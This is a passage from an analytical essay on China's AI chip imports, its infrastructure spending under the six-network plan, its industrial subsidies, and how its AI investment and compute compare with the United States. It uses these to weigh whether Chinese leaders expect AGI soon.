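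The chips then arrived slowly. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 by mid-August, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). In early November, AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. On 17 November Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, but gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

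Meanwhile, Chinese companies had become much keener to buy Nvidia chips. BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) reports that the three companies ordered more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500 cards, at about 11,400 dollars each. These cards perform about as well as the RTX 6000D, which Chinese buyers had avoided a year earlier. Nvidia may be able to supply only 5 to 10 per cent of the order. Kwon says the companies want the cards mainly for inference. The cards are a poor substitute for the H200 in training.

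### How much compute China gave up

The Hong Kong stockpile gives a rough upper estimate of the compute China loses by limiting imports. Nvidia rates the H200 at about 990 trillion calculations a second with 16-bit numbers, so 600,000 of them have a theoretical capacity of about 594 EFLOPS. For comparison, 赛格大道 expects China's most advanced lines to make about 2.6 million AI chips in 2026. Those chips vary widely in speed, so the table below assumes an average of either 300 trillion calculations a second, slightly less than Nvidia's old A100, or 800 trillion, close to the usual rating of Huawei's Ascend 910C.

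The figure of 600,000 may be far too high. It comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, which show 2.4 billion dollars of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In late 2025 a server with eight H200s cost about 2 million yuan in China, or roughly 37,000 dollars per chip. At that price, 2.4 billion dollars buys about 65,000 chips, and buyers could have bought 600,000 only if each cost 4,000 dollars. Nvidia may not have counted the stored chips as sold yet, or the sources may have been wrong. Another estimate comes from the companies' own requests, which came to more than 400,000 chips if Zafar is right.

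| H200s kept out | Theoretical capacity | Share of China's 2026 output, at 300 trillion per Chinese chip | Share at 800 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600,000 (reported stockpile) | 594 EFLOPS | 76% | 29% |
| 400,000 (minimum implied by requests) | 396 EFLOPS | 51% | 19% |
| 65,000 (suggested by Nvidia's sales) | 64 EFLOPS | 8% | 3% |

If either of the larger counts is right, China gave up the equivalent of a fifth to three-quarters of a year's domestic production. The loss for training would be greater, because Chinese chips still lack some of the H200's capabilities and Nvidia's software is easier to use.

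The limits matter most to individual labs. Suppose again that training a model takes 10^26 calculations and that a lab gets 35 per cent of its chips' theoretical speed. Training would take about 11 months on the 10,000 H200s that ByteDance received, but about a month on 100,000. Each approved company could have bought roughly 100,000 under its American licence, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). ByteDance has plenty of other chips, so it wouldn't have to wait 11 months, but it could train and test models much faster with the full allowance.

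### Whether a government expecting AGI would refuse chips

A government that expected AGI within two or three years should have taken every H200 it could get. Its labs were short of compute, and being first to AGI could be worth far more than a few years of extra sales for Chinese chipmakers. Huawei and its rivals could probably have sold nearly everything they made anyway, because China's chip shortage is so large.

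Imports could still hurt Chinese chipmakers by keeping developers on Nvidia's software. Developers used to that software have been reluctant to move to Chinese chips, and they would have less reason to switch if H200s were plentiful.

Whether protecting Chinese chipmakers is worth a chip shortage today depends on when leaders expect AGI. Suppose, in an invented example, that Chinese factories add 1,000 EFLOPS of AI chips this year. If the government allows imports, domestic output grows by 30 per cent a year, and China also gets 600 EFLOPS of foreign chips a year for three years, until Washington cuts them off. If it refuses imports, domestic output grows by 50 per cent a year, because developers have to make Chinese chips work and buyers pay for better ones.

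| Total added by the end of | With imports | Without imports |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1,600 EFLOPS | 1,000 EFLOPS |
| Year 2 | 3,500 | 2,500 |
| Year 3 | 5,790 | 4,750 |
| Year 4 | 7,987 | 8,125 |

Refusing imports doesn't leave China with more compute until the fourth year, or until the seventh if it raises growth to just 35 per cent. The smaller gain may be more realistic, because American controls on chipmaking machines have limited how many advanced chips SMIC can produce, however many customers it has. The import limits are good evidence that Chinese leaders didn't expect AGI by about 2028, but very weak evidence about whether they expect it in the 2030s.

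This concern for domestic industry is the best-supported explanation for the limits. Officials made companies justify each purchase of H200s over Chinese chips and wanted them to run their finished models mainly on Chinese chips. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* also attributes the limits to the priority Beijing gives its own chipmakers. The draft target of 80 per cent domestic technology for the computing network is consistent with that priority.

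The July exemptions suggest that Beijing wanted more than industrial upgrading, because they went to leading AI developers for training. Otherwise it could have given the chips to carmakers or hospitals, or kept them all out. Beijing let in enough foreign chips to keep a few labs near the frontier while protecting other buyers' demand for Chinese ones, which is roughly what a government hedging on AGI would do. But the exemptions were small. According to The Straits Times, a single data centre can use more than 400,000 newer, more powerful Nvidia chips, twice the number Beijing was considering for the whole country.

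Chinese leaders also had good reason to fear another American embargo. Washington had banned the H200 and then allowed it, and Nvidia stopped shipping it less than a year after Trump's decision. But chips that a company already owns keep working after an embargo, so China could have responded to that fear by stockpiling foreign chips as well as building its own factories.

Beijing cited cybersecurity, and refusing the chips would make sense if it thought the United States could spy through them or switch them off. That concern fits the ban in state-funded data centres, some of which may handle government work. It explains the H200 limits less well. DeepSeek's research would be an obvious target for spies, and officials who seriously suspected a hidden flaw would hardly have let the company train its models on these chips.

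There is little evidence that the limits were also a bargaining tactic, though they may have been, since the two governments were negotiating over trade and Beijing would have liked access to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. News reports on the limits don't mention any concession Beijing demanded for letting H200s in, and Washington hasn't opened Blackwell sales to China. When The Straits Times reported the July exemptions, a Chinese embassy spokesperson spoke only generally about cooperation and stable supply chains.

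### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese companies could get some of the missing compute elsewhere, which reduced the effect of the limits. Small quantities of H200s entered the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes. By the end of October, sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan for an eight-chip H200 server, about three times the price a year before. Servers with Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. If smugglers had been able to meet demand, prices wouldn't have risen so steeply.

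Renting computing power abroad probably helped more. ByteDance's investments in Malaysia show that a Chinese lab can train on advanced American chips without importing them, and Beijing can protect the market for Chinese chips at home while its labs use Nvidia's abroad. James reports that most of each company's H200 allowance has to stay outside the mainland, so some of the chips Beijing kept out may still be available to Chinese developers. Those in Hong Kong are of little use for now because, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, the city can't supply enough electricity to run them.

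Chinese labs' access to rented chips overseas weakens the argument that limiting chip imports shows leaders don't expect AGI soon. A government that did expect it soon might tolerate the limits if its labs could do their most important training abroad. But the labs were still struggling to find enough computing power in July 2026, so the overseas supply evidently didn't meet their needs. It also depended on American permission, which an anxious government would not want to rely on.

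The United States has since made that route much harder. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule to stop companies using data centres in third countries to get around the export controls. Under the rule, a data centre needs a licence for advanced chips if it provides "significant" computing power to a company headquartered in China. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the rule took effect on 19 November, although Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports a 90-day delay for overseas data centres.

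The new rule makes Beijing's next decision on imports better evidence of whether its leaders expect AGI than its earlier decisions were. If Chinese labs lose the chips they rent abroad, they will need the H200s waiting in Hong Kong more. A government that expected AGI within a few years would then have a strong reason to let the stockpile in quickly, as far as the American licences allow. If the labs lose the rented chips and Beijing still keeps the H200s out, overseas training will no longer explain the refusal.

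## AI spending beside China's other state priorities

China expects to invest more in underground pipes by 2030 than in its national computing network. The NDRC estimates about 5 trillion yuan for the pipes, which carry water, gas, sewage and heat, and cites a forecast of 4 trillion for computing. Both are among the "six networks" in the 2026–30 plan. If Chinese leaders regard AI as exceptional, computing should stand out from the other five networks in size, growth or how the state funds it.

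### Computing among the six networks

CCTV Finance's *未来5年，超20万亿元投向这里* (2026) gives a sum for each network. The last column is each sum's yearly average divided by China's 2025 GDP, which the NDRC's *关于2025年国民经济和社会发展计划执行情况与2026年国民经济和社会发展计划草案的报告* (2026) puts at 140.19 trillion yuan.

| Network | Investment, 2026–30 | Average per year | Share of 2025 GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | Over 6 trillion yuan | 1.2 trillion | 0.9% |
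| Power grid | Over 5 trillion | 1 trillion | 0.7% |
| Underground pipes | About 5 trillion | 1 trillion | 0.7% |
| Computing | About 4 trillion | 0.8 trillion | 0.6% |
| Logistics | 3.6–4.3 trillion | 0.7–0.9 trillion | 0.5–0.6% |
| Communications | About 1.3 trillion | 0.26 trillion | 0.2% |
| **All six** | **25–26 trillion** | **5–5.2 trillion** | **3.6–3.7%** |

The lower total comes from Caixin's *China’s Next Infrastructure Push Is Bigger — and More Complicated* (2026) and the higher one from CCTV Finance. Computing gets about 15 per cent of either total. Yearly spending on computing is a larger share of GDP than the 0.4 per cent that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each reached at their peaks, but so is yearly spending on water, power, pipes and logistics, so a share this large doesn't by itself show that China is racing to build AGI.

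Some of these sums are more official than others. The NDRC gave the grid and pipe figures as planned investment, while the computing figure came from unnamed institutions. The logistics range is an estimate by the brokerage CITIC Securities. The government's own logistics plan, as summarised in the State Council's *China Sets 2030 Goals for Logistics Network Development* (2026), sets a target of cutting logistics costs by 0.8 percentage points to 13.1 per cent of GDP.

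The computing figure may also be too high. The Hangzhou government's *China to invest 3.8 trillion yuan in information infrastructure by 2030* (2026) also reports MIIT's target of 3.8 trillion yuan. If communications take 1.3 trillion of that, only 2.5 trillion remains for computing, or half a trillion a year. The ministry probably leaves out some private data centres that the other forecasters included.

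Provincial totals are even less reliable. People's Daily Online's *6つのネットワークの構築が全面推進 複数の省が1兆元超プロジェクトの実施を決定* (2026) reports that Sichuan has prepared six-network projects worth more than 2 trillion yuan, Hubei more than 3 trillion and Hunan more than 1.1 trillion. If all 31 provincial-level regions averaged as much, the total would be about 63 trillion, well over twice the national forecast. Many of these projects will presumably never get funding.

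The networks differ more in how the state pays for them than in their totals. In 2026 the central government set aside 160 billion yuan for underground pipes from its ultra-long special bonds, which it repays over decades. Water also depends heavily on public money. Xinhua reports that water projects attracted 10.8 billion yuan of private capital in the first half of 2026, less than 2 per cent of what the network needs at its planned pace. Computing relies mainly on companies that expect a profit, and CCTV Finance mentions no similar bond allocation for it.

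Government borrowing for pipes is better evidence of official priorities than a forecast of Alibaba's investment. The draft computing plan that Bloomberg described would change this comparison, because it also relies on government bonds.

China's national AI fund has 60 billion yuan, less than the cost of a single new shipping channel at the Three Gorges Dam. Work on the channel began in 2026 and will cost 77.2 billion yuan, according to the *People's Daily* in July.

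The government doesn't seem to have put computing first either. Logistics was the first of the six networks to get its own implementation plan, in late August. The NDRC was then still working out how to finance the programme, and in late November officials were still drawing up plans for the later stages.

### Why a planner would build data centres anyway

The government presents the six networks mainly as a way to support the economy. Xinhua's *China's massive infrastructure push targets domestic demand, growth stabilization* (2026) ties them to weak domestic demand and uncertainty abroad. At a national meeting on investment in August, the NDRC and other ministries made them one of seven tasks for keeping investment stable. The Straits Times adds that the pipes should create construction work during the property downturn.

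Planners hope for what economists call a multiplier effect. When a city hires a company to lay pipes, the company pays workers and buys steel, and the workers and steelmakers then spend some of that money on other things. The *People's Daily* overseas edition reported in May 2026 that a trillion yuan spent on traditional infrastructure adds 0.7 to 0.9 trillion to GDP directly and 2 to 2.6 trillion indirectly, and that computing and 5G should have a larger effect. In July the newspaper gave a multiplier of about 1.5 for traditional infrastructure and roughly twice that for the six networks. The two sets of figures don't match well and both come from unnamed institutions, so they are better evidence of what officials want to believe than of what the projects will do.

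If creating jobs were the only aim, the state would spend on pipes rather than data centres. CCTV News's *数万亿元，为何投向这“六张网”？* (2026) says that the pipes will support about 2.8 million jobs a year and that the water network will create more than 3 million. It gives no figure for computing, and a finished data centre needs few staff.

Data centres have other attractions. China already has the world's largest high-speed rail and motorway networks, so it has fewer obviously useful railways and roads left to build. Demand for AI is also growing fast. CCTV News reports that the number of tokens China's AI models handle each day rose more than 1,400-fold in two years. If companies pay for most of the construction, the government can raise investment without borrowing much more.

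Limits on foreign chips also make data centres more useful as stimulus. Suppose a data centre costs 10 billion yuan, including 6 billion for chips. If the chips come from abroad, only 4 billion goes to Chinese suppliers at first, whereas most of the 10 billion stays in China if Huawei makes them. A rule favouring Chinese chips would therefore appeal to officials worried about growth as well as those worried about American sanctions.

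A planner who chooses data centres for these reasons has to expect people to keep using AI but needs no opinion about AGI. Many data centres have spare capacity, but planners also aim to build other infrastructure ahead of demand. In its English summary of the MIIT plan, the Hangzhou government describes building information infrastructure with "moderate overcapacity". The Chinese phrase is probably *shidu chaoqian*, "moderately ahead of demand", which planners apply to infrastructure in general. They don't want too much spare capacity, and CCTV Finance warns local governments against projects that would leave equipment idle.

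The Straits Times gives more weight to rivalry with the United States and describes the power, water and communications networks partly as support for AI. On that view, AI spending is more than 4 trillion yuan, because data centres also need electricity and fast cables.

Probably only a small part of the electricity grid spending is for AI. The Straits Times reports that data centres use almost twice the annual output of the Three Gorges Dam, which generates roughly 100 billion kilowatt-hours in a good year. China used more than 10 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, so data centres account for about 2 per cent. Their share of new demand is higher because they are growing fast. But even if a fifth of the grid spending and all the communications spending were for AI, the total would be about 6.3 trillion yuan, only slightly more than spending on the water network.

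The spending on pipes shows that AI has not crowded out everything else, but it is still only weak evidence against a race to AGI. Pipes and data centres need different workers and equipment, and the main shortage in Chinese AI is of good chips. A leader who expected AGI in 2029 could cancel every pipe in the plan without getting many more chips from SMIC.

### AI's share of support for industry

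Infrastructure budgets leave out most of what China does for favoured industries, such as cheap loans and tax breaks. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and the IMF reached their estimates of the total in different ways:

| | CSIS | IMF |
|---|---|---|
| **Published** | 2022 | 2025 |
| **Estimate** | At least 1.73% of GDP, in 2019 | About 4% of GDP a year |
| **Method** | Adds up the kinds of support that researchers can measure, with cautious assumptions | Uses listed companies' accounts and the land registry to work out what the support would cost as government spending |
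| **Same share of 2025 GDP** | 2.4 trillion yuan | 5.6 trillion yuan |

The CSIS study *Red Ink* (DiPippo, Mazzocco and Kennedy, 2022) defines industrial policy as state action that shifts resources towards particular firms or sectors, and excludes infrastructure, education and farm subsidies. Its total of 248 billion dollars still exceeded an outside estimate of China's defence spending for the same year. Kennedy later raised the estimate, according to The Wire China, mainly because he put a higher value on cheap credit and delayed loan repayments for state-owned companies. *Industrial Policy in China*, by the IMF economists Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao (2025), also estimates that the support lowers the economy's productivity by about 1.2 per cent, because it moves money and land to firms that use them less well.

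AI's part of this total can only be estimated roughly. If Big Fund III's shareholders pay over ten years, the fund and the AI megaproject together provide about 35 billion yuan a year. That is 1.4 per cent of the CSIS total and 0.6 per cent of the IMF's. The 35 billion yuan figure leaves out local subsidies and bank loans, but it counts the funds' share purchases in full, even though the state may get that money back.

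AI spending would be much higher, equal to 18 per cent of the CSIS total or 8 per cent of the IMF's, if it included the 400 billion yuan a year in the draft computing plan that Bloomberg reported. These percentages are too high, because the CSIS definition excludes infrastructure and a commercial data centre is only partly a subsidy. If the true share is anywhere between the lower and higher estimates, most of China's industrial support goes to other things.

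### Earlier industrial drives

Of the industries China has backed before, chips have the clearest total. A CSIS report cited by Tom's Hardware puts Chinese support for chipmaking at about 142 billion dollars between 2014 and 2023, using figures compiled by a consultancy and the American chip industry's trade association. That is roughly 95 billion yuan a year, or 0.1 per cent of GDP. The computing forecast is eight times as large in yuan, but most of it is ordinary business investment, which the chip figure is not meant to cover.

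The same difficulty affects comparisons with electric cars, high-speed rail and solar power. A total for high-speed rail is mostly the cost of building lines, which passengers partly repay through fares. For electric cars, the main items are payments to buyers, tax exemptions and government purchases. Solar manufacturers benefited from cheap land and credit, while solar farms received guaranteed electricity prices. Ranking AI against these programmes by headline total would mix construction costs with subsidies, and the AI total would depend on whether it included Alibaba's data centres.

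State support for electric cars is easier to compare. The Wire China reports that government departments bought more than 40 per cent of the electric vehicles sold in China between 2009 and 2017. Few private drivers wanted them at first, so the state created a market. AI companies need less of this help because they already have more customers than they can supply with computing power. To spend heavily on electric cars for years, leaders only had to think that China could win a large new industry, not that the cars would transform the world. They could support AI for the same reason.

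### Whether AI's share is rising

Fast growth in the AI budget could be a sign that China's leaders had changed their minds, even if the budget was still ordinary in size. The six networks together will cost nearly 50 per cent more than the same sectors did in 2021–25, according to an estimate by China Securities in The Straits Times. That implies spending of about 17.5 trillion yuan on those sectors in the earlier period.

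Spending on computing has almost certainly grown faster than that. For computing to have had its current 15 per cent share in 2021–25, it would have needed about 2.7 trillion yuan, which is very unlikely because ChatGPT appeared only at the end of 2022. But the exact increase is uncertain. Comparing the new 800 billion yuan a year with the under 20 billion that "eastern data, western computing" received in its early years would suggest a 40-fold rise, but mostly because the first figure includes private companies and the second covers only one state programme.

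The official figures for the power grid can mislead in a similar way. CCTV Finance compares the new 5 trillion yuan with 2.85 trillion in 2021–25, an increase of 75 per cent. However, the IEA's *15th Five-Year Plan for Power Grid Development* says that State Grid, the larger of the two main grid companies, will invest up to 4 trillion, 40 per cent more than before. This implies that State Grid alone spent about 2.86 trillion in the earlier period, so the 2.85 trillion seems to leave out the other company. Grid investment is probably growing by closer to 40 per cent.

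AI's rise has not required cuts to the rest of the programme. The other five networks should receive about 22 trillion yuan by 2030. That is about a quarter more than in 2021–25 if China spent nothing on computing in those years, and the increase is larger if it spent anything. Under the race hypothesis, other programmes would lose money to AI, but that hasn't happened at this level.

China's three big state-controlled telecom companies are choosing AI over other investment. Ning reports in *China's Big Three Telcos Shift Spending Focus to Computing Power* that China Mobile is cutting investment in traditional networks while sharply increasing it in computing. One of the three companies is putting more than 35 per cent of its 2026 capital expenditure into computing. But their revenue growth is slowing and demand for computing isn't, so a private telecom company would have had good reason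 to do the same.

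## How Chinese and American spending compare

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend about six times as much in 2026 as China's national computing network is likely to receive in an average year. The network is likely to receive 4 trillion yuan over five years, which is 589 billion dollars, or 118 billion a year, at Xinhua's exchange rate of about 6.8 yuan to the dollar. Early in 2026 the four companies had announced about 650 billion dollars of AI spending for that year, according to Brookings, which made the Chinese figure 18 per cent of the American one. By late October they planned to spend between 720 and 740 billion, which lowered the ratio to about 16 per cent.

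That ratio compares a forecast of combined state and private spending with company budgets that include no government money. The two governments' own AI budgets are much closer in size.

### Government money

*Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), a study by the American security company Recorded Future, claims that China's central government spends only slightly less on AI than Washington. It puts US federal spending on AI and information technology research at $11.2 billion in the 2025 budget year, up from $8.2 billion in 2021. The Defense Department and its research agency, DARPA, account for about $3.4 billion of the 2025 total. Most of the remaining civilian money pays for other kinds of computing, and $2.8 billion goes to what the government classes as AI.

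For China, Recorded Future estimates "several billion" dollars a year, with low confidence. It started from the megaproject, the NSFC's grants for information science, three institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the state key laboratories. Some of these items are small. The education ministry and the Academy budgeted 2.4 billion yuan for research at the key laboratories they supervise. If every laboratory got the same amount, those in information and communications would get about 29 per cent, or roughly 100 million dollars, and only some of that pays for AI.

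Recorded Future calls the gap a "small margin" in its summary, but later says that Washington may spend up to several billion dollars a year more. That gap is small compared with Amazon's budget, but it could mean that Washington spends twice as much as Beijing. The claim is plausible for civilian research, though the Chinese estimate is too imprecise to establish it.

A research budget also buys more in China, because salaries take up much of it and are lower there. Economists adjust for this with purchasing power parity, an exchange rate based on what money buys in each country. The adjustment roughly doubles the value of a Chinese budget, which might be enough to close the gap with American spending.

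Chip subsidies are larger than the research budgets in both countries:

| Central government money per year | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian AI research | $2.8 billion | Several billion (low confidence) |
| Military AI and computing research | $3.4 billion | Not published |
| Support for chipmakers | About $8 billion | About $5 billion |

The American chip figure is the 39 billion dollars of factory grants in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, spread over five years. The Chinese figure is what Big Fund III's shareholders would pay each year if they paid in evenly over ten years. Both leave out tax credits, and the Chinese figure also leaves out cheap loans. If "several billion" means three billion, China's total excluding its military research is about 8 billion dollars, or nearly 60 per cent of the American 14 billion.

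Both governments have also bought shares in companies. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel for 8.9 billion dollars, most of which it had already promised Intel under the CHIPS Act. China's national AI fund has almost exactly the same amount available to invest. The table already includes the CHIPS Act and Big Fund III, so adding either sum to the totals would count it twice.

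China spends more than the United States once the comparison includes local governments and state-owned companies. Recorded Future calculates from the study by Beraja and colleagues that guidance funds invested an average of 16.7 billion dollars a year in AI companies between 2013 and 2023, though the study's broad definition of an AI company may inflate this figure. American states have nothing on that scale. New York's Empire AI, a computing centre for researchers, has received a total of 565 million dollars from public and private sources.

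Adding the guidance funds raises the Chinese total to about 25 billion dollars a year, nearly twice the American total. The draft computing plan that Bloomberg reported would add another 59 billion a year, bringing the Chinese total to about six times the American one. But state telecom companies would build most of those data centres to earn money from them, as Amazon does with its own. American states also subsidise private data centres by exempting them from sales tax, and none of these totals include those exemptions.

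### Company budgets

The comparison reverses again for private spending. The table combines company forecasts collected in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) with the Chinese budgets that 赛格大道 reports.

| Company | Planned investment in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Google | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion |
| ByteDance | At least $44 billion |
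| Alibaba | More than $29 billion |
| Tencent | About $27 billion |

The three Chinese companies together plan to spend about 100 billion dollars, or 14 per cent of the American total. Chinese budgets have been rising too. Alibaba's plan to invest more than 53 billion dollars in AI over three years, cited in another Brookings article, works out to about 18 billion a year, well below the company's reported budget for 2026.

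Figures for the state telecom companies are less complete. If we assume the three spend 100 billion yuan on computing, they and the three private companies would together invest about 780 billion yuan this year. That is close to the network forecast's average of 800 billion a year, so the two figures may well include much of the same spending.

China's total depends heavily on how much of the private companies' spending is already included in the 4 trillion yuan. It ranges from 118 billion dollars a year, or 16 per cent of the American figure, if all of it is included, to 218 billion, or 30 per cent, if none is. A safer method is to start from the draft plan reported by Bloomberg, which covers the state telecoms but not private companies, and add the three private budgets. That gives about 159 billion dollars, or 22 per cent of the American figure, if Beijing carries out the draft in full.

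The American total also needs correcting, because Amazon's capital expenditure includes warehouses and delivery equipment. Only about 65 per cent of it went to the company's cloud business in the third quarter. If the share was similar for the rest of the year, about 77 billion dollars had little to do with AI, and removing it would raise the ratio to 18 per cent.

The total omits other American spending. Meta is contributing only a fifth of the 41 billion dollar cost of two data centres in Louisiana and Texas, which it will lease once they are built. EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026) cites an estimate of nearly 800 billion dollars by the data company FactSet, which includes finance leases and customer prepayments and would lower the ratio to 15 per cent.

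The difference is smaller as a share of national output. Forecast Chinese spending averages 0.57 per cent of GDP a year. The four American companies' budgets equal about 2.4 per cent of an American economy of roughly 31 trillion dollars, although the companies spend some of their budgets abroad. China's share is therefore about a quarter of the American one.

The gap will probably widen in 2027. Fitzgerald expects the four companies to spend about $1 trillion together, more than eight times the Chinese yearly average. Google alone has committed to $924 billion of future purchases, more than one and a half times the network forecast for all five years. China would have to invest much more towards the end of its plan to keep the ratio the same.

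### What a dollar buys

Data-centre buildings cost less in China than in the United States, but chips cost more for the same computing power. *Huawei Horinger*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, describes one of China's largest AI data centres, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia. Its machines draw about 170 megawatts, and Epoch estimates that it has cost 6.4 billion dollars so far. It gives Huawei the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit.

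Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, explain how Epoch reached this number. They estimated each building's power use from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside, mostly the Ascend 910C. A 910C does about 76 per cent of the work of an H100, while Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 do about two and a half times as much as an H100. The site's computing power could equal that of anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s.

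Horinger therefore gets the equivalent of about 480 H100s from each megawatt. A data centre full of B300s, at 14 kilowatts per eight-chip server, would get the equivalent of about 1,400. If a megawatt of data centre costs the same in both countries, a dollar spent in America buys about three times as much computing power as one spent in China. Adjusting for this lowers the ratio of Chinese to American spending from 16 per cent to about 5 per cent, with a range of 2 to 10 per cent because of the uncertainty about Horinger's chips.

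The assumption of equal costs is weak. Epoch's estimates for Horinger come to about $38 million per megawatt at every stage of construction, so Epoch seems to have calculated them from the power use without seeing Huawei's accounts. The real cost could be much lower, especially since Huawei makes the chips itself.

Chinese companies would get more computing power for their money with Nvidia's H200 chips, which Beijing has mostly kept out. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that with chips of that generation China could build training clusters as capable as American ones for about 50 per cent more money. The ratio would then be about 11 per cent. Newer chips would help less because B300 servers cost so much more in China.

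Cheaper construction in China would only slightly narrow the gap with American spending, because buildings are the smaller part of the cost. About 35 per cent of Google's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on data centres and the rest on servers and networking equipment. If China could build for half the American price, a generous assumption, a data centre with its equipment would cost about 17 per cent less. Adjusting for this would raise the ratio of Chinese to American spending from 16 to 20 per cent.

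Cheap electricity makes little difference to this comparison, just as it makes little difference to DeepSeek. If electricity costs about 5 American cents per kilowatt-hour in Inner Mongolia and 8 in the United States, a data centre in Inner Mongolia saves about 250,000 dollars a year per megawatt, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building that megawatt. Huawei's chips also need about three times as much electricity as American chips for the same work, so powering the same amount of computing would still cost nearly twice as much in China.

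China's advantage in electricity is how much it can supply. Yew and Wen (2026) argue in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* that the country's huge power construction programme could help it catch up. American companies do run into physical limits. Microsoft cut its planned 2026 spending by 5 billion dollars because other companies delivered capacity late.

The next table applies each change separately to the starting ratio, except in the last row.

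| Change to the comparison | China as a share of the American figure |
|---|---|
| None ($118 billion against $730 billion) | 16% |
| Leave out Amazon's spending outside its cloud business | 18% |
| Use FactSet's wider American total | 15% |
| Count the draft state plan plus three private companies | 22% |
| Assume the forecast contains no private company's budget | 30% |
| Measure both against GDP | 24% |
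| Halve the cost of Chinese buildings | 20% |
| Allow for H200-generation chips | 11% |
| Allow for Huawei chips | 5% |
| Allow for Huawei chips and halve the cost of buildings | 7% |

Adjusting for chip quality changes the comparison more than any other adjustment. Even if China is spending twice the forecast, it may be buying only about a tenth as much computing power as the four American companies.

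### Who has the world's AI compute

Counting chips avoids many of the problems of comparing spending. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022 about 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The estimate relies mainly on customs records. Factories in Taiwan package almost all advanced AI chips, so shipments from the island show where most of them go next.

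The American share of AI compute is growing. According to 蕃新聞's *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (2026), a Taiwanese report on Epoch's data, the United States acquired 78 per cent of new compute in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 per cent of the chips by number, and its average chip is about half as powerful as the average elsewhere.

Epoch AI also counts chips by owner, and China does worse on that measure. At the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the computing power in the leading AI chips sold in recent years. Five American companies, the four above and Oracle, owned 71 per cent, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

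Both counts miss some of what China uses:

- **Smuggled chips.** Epoch thinks smugglers brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total. Its range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Including them would raise the Chinese companies' share from just over 5 to about 8 per cent.
- **Rented chips abroad.** A Nvidia chip that ByteDance rents in Malaysia counts as Malaysian by location and usually as someone else's by ownership.
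- **Smaller chipmakers.** The ownership data cover chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon, as Epoch AI explains. They leave out more than 100,000 Zhenwu chips that Alibaba designed for its own cloud.

Epoch AI made two separate estimates of chip smuggling into China. One starts from reported cases of chips leaving legal supply chains and allows for false reports and undetected cases. The other starts from the number of sellers inside China and the volumes they handle. Every smuggled chip has to leave a legal supply chain and find a buyer, so the two estimates should roughly agree, and their ranges do overlap substantially. Trade records also point to smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

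China's official total is fairly close to Epoch's figures. Tao (2025) reports in *China's AI compute centers* that China had 788 EFLOPS at 16-bit precision in June 2025. A year later, the government reported 2,185 EFLOPS and announced growth of 177 per cent. That is exactly the increase from Tao's figure, so the government's total is probably at 16-bit precision too. It equals about 2.2 million H100s. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, has the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, which is about 14 times the computing power of Horinger and about half the official total for all of China.

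Other estimates of the American lead vary. Epoch's customs figures imply about seven to one. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine to one, and Tao cites an earlier Epoch estimate of about five to one. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat counts of Chinese systems as lower bounds because the counts include only systems that researchers have verified. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls for Washington to require something like identity checks on cloud customers because the uncertainty is so great.

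China is much closer to the United States in data centre capacity than in chips. Everlyn and colleagues expect the United States to have 56 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2026 and China to have more than 24, or about 43 per cent of the American level. China's AI compute is only about 14 per cent of the American level, based on the customs figures. The comparison is rough because the gigawatts include data centres for websites and company records, but it suggests that China has found it far easier to build data centres than to get good chips for them.

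### Whose expectations the gap reflects

Most American AI spending comes from companies, so it shows what their managers expect but is weak evidence of the American government's views. The investments are a sacrifice for the four companies, which had 62 billion dollars left after making them in the year to September 2026, down from 209 billion a year earlier. Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more cash than they took in during the third quarter.

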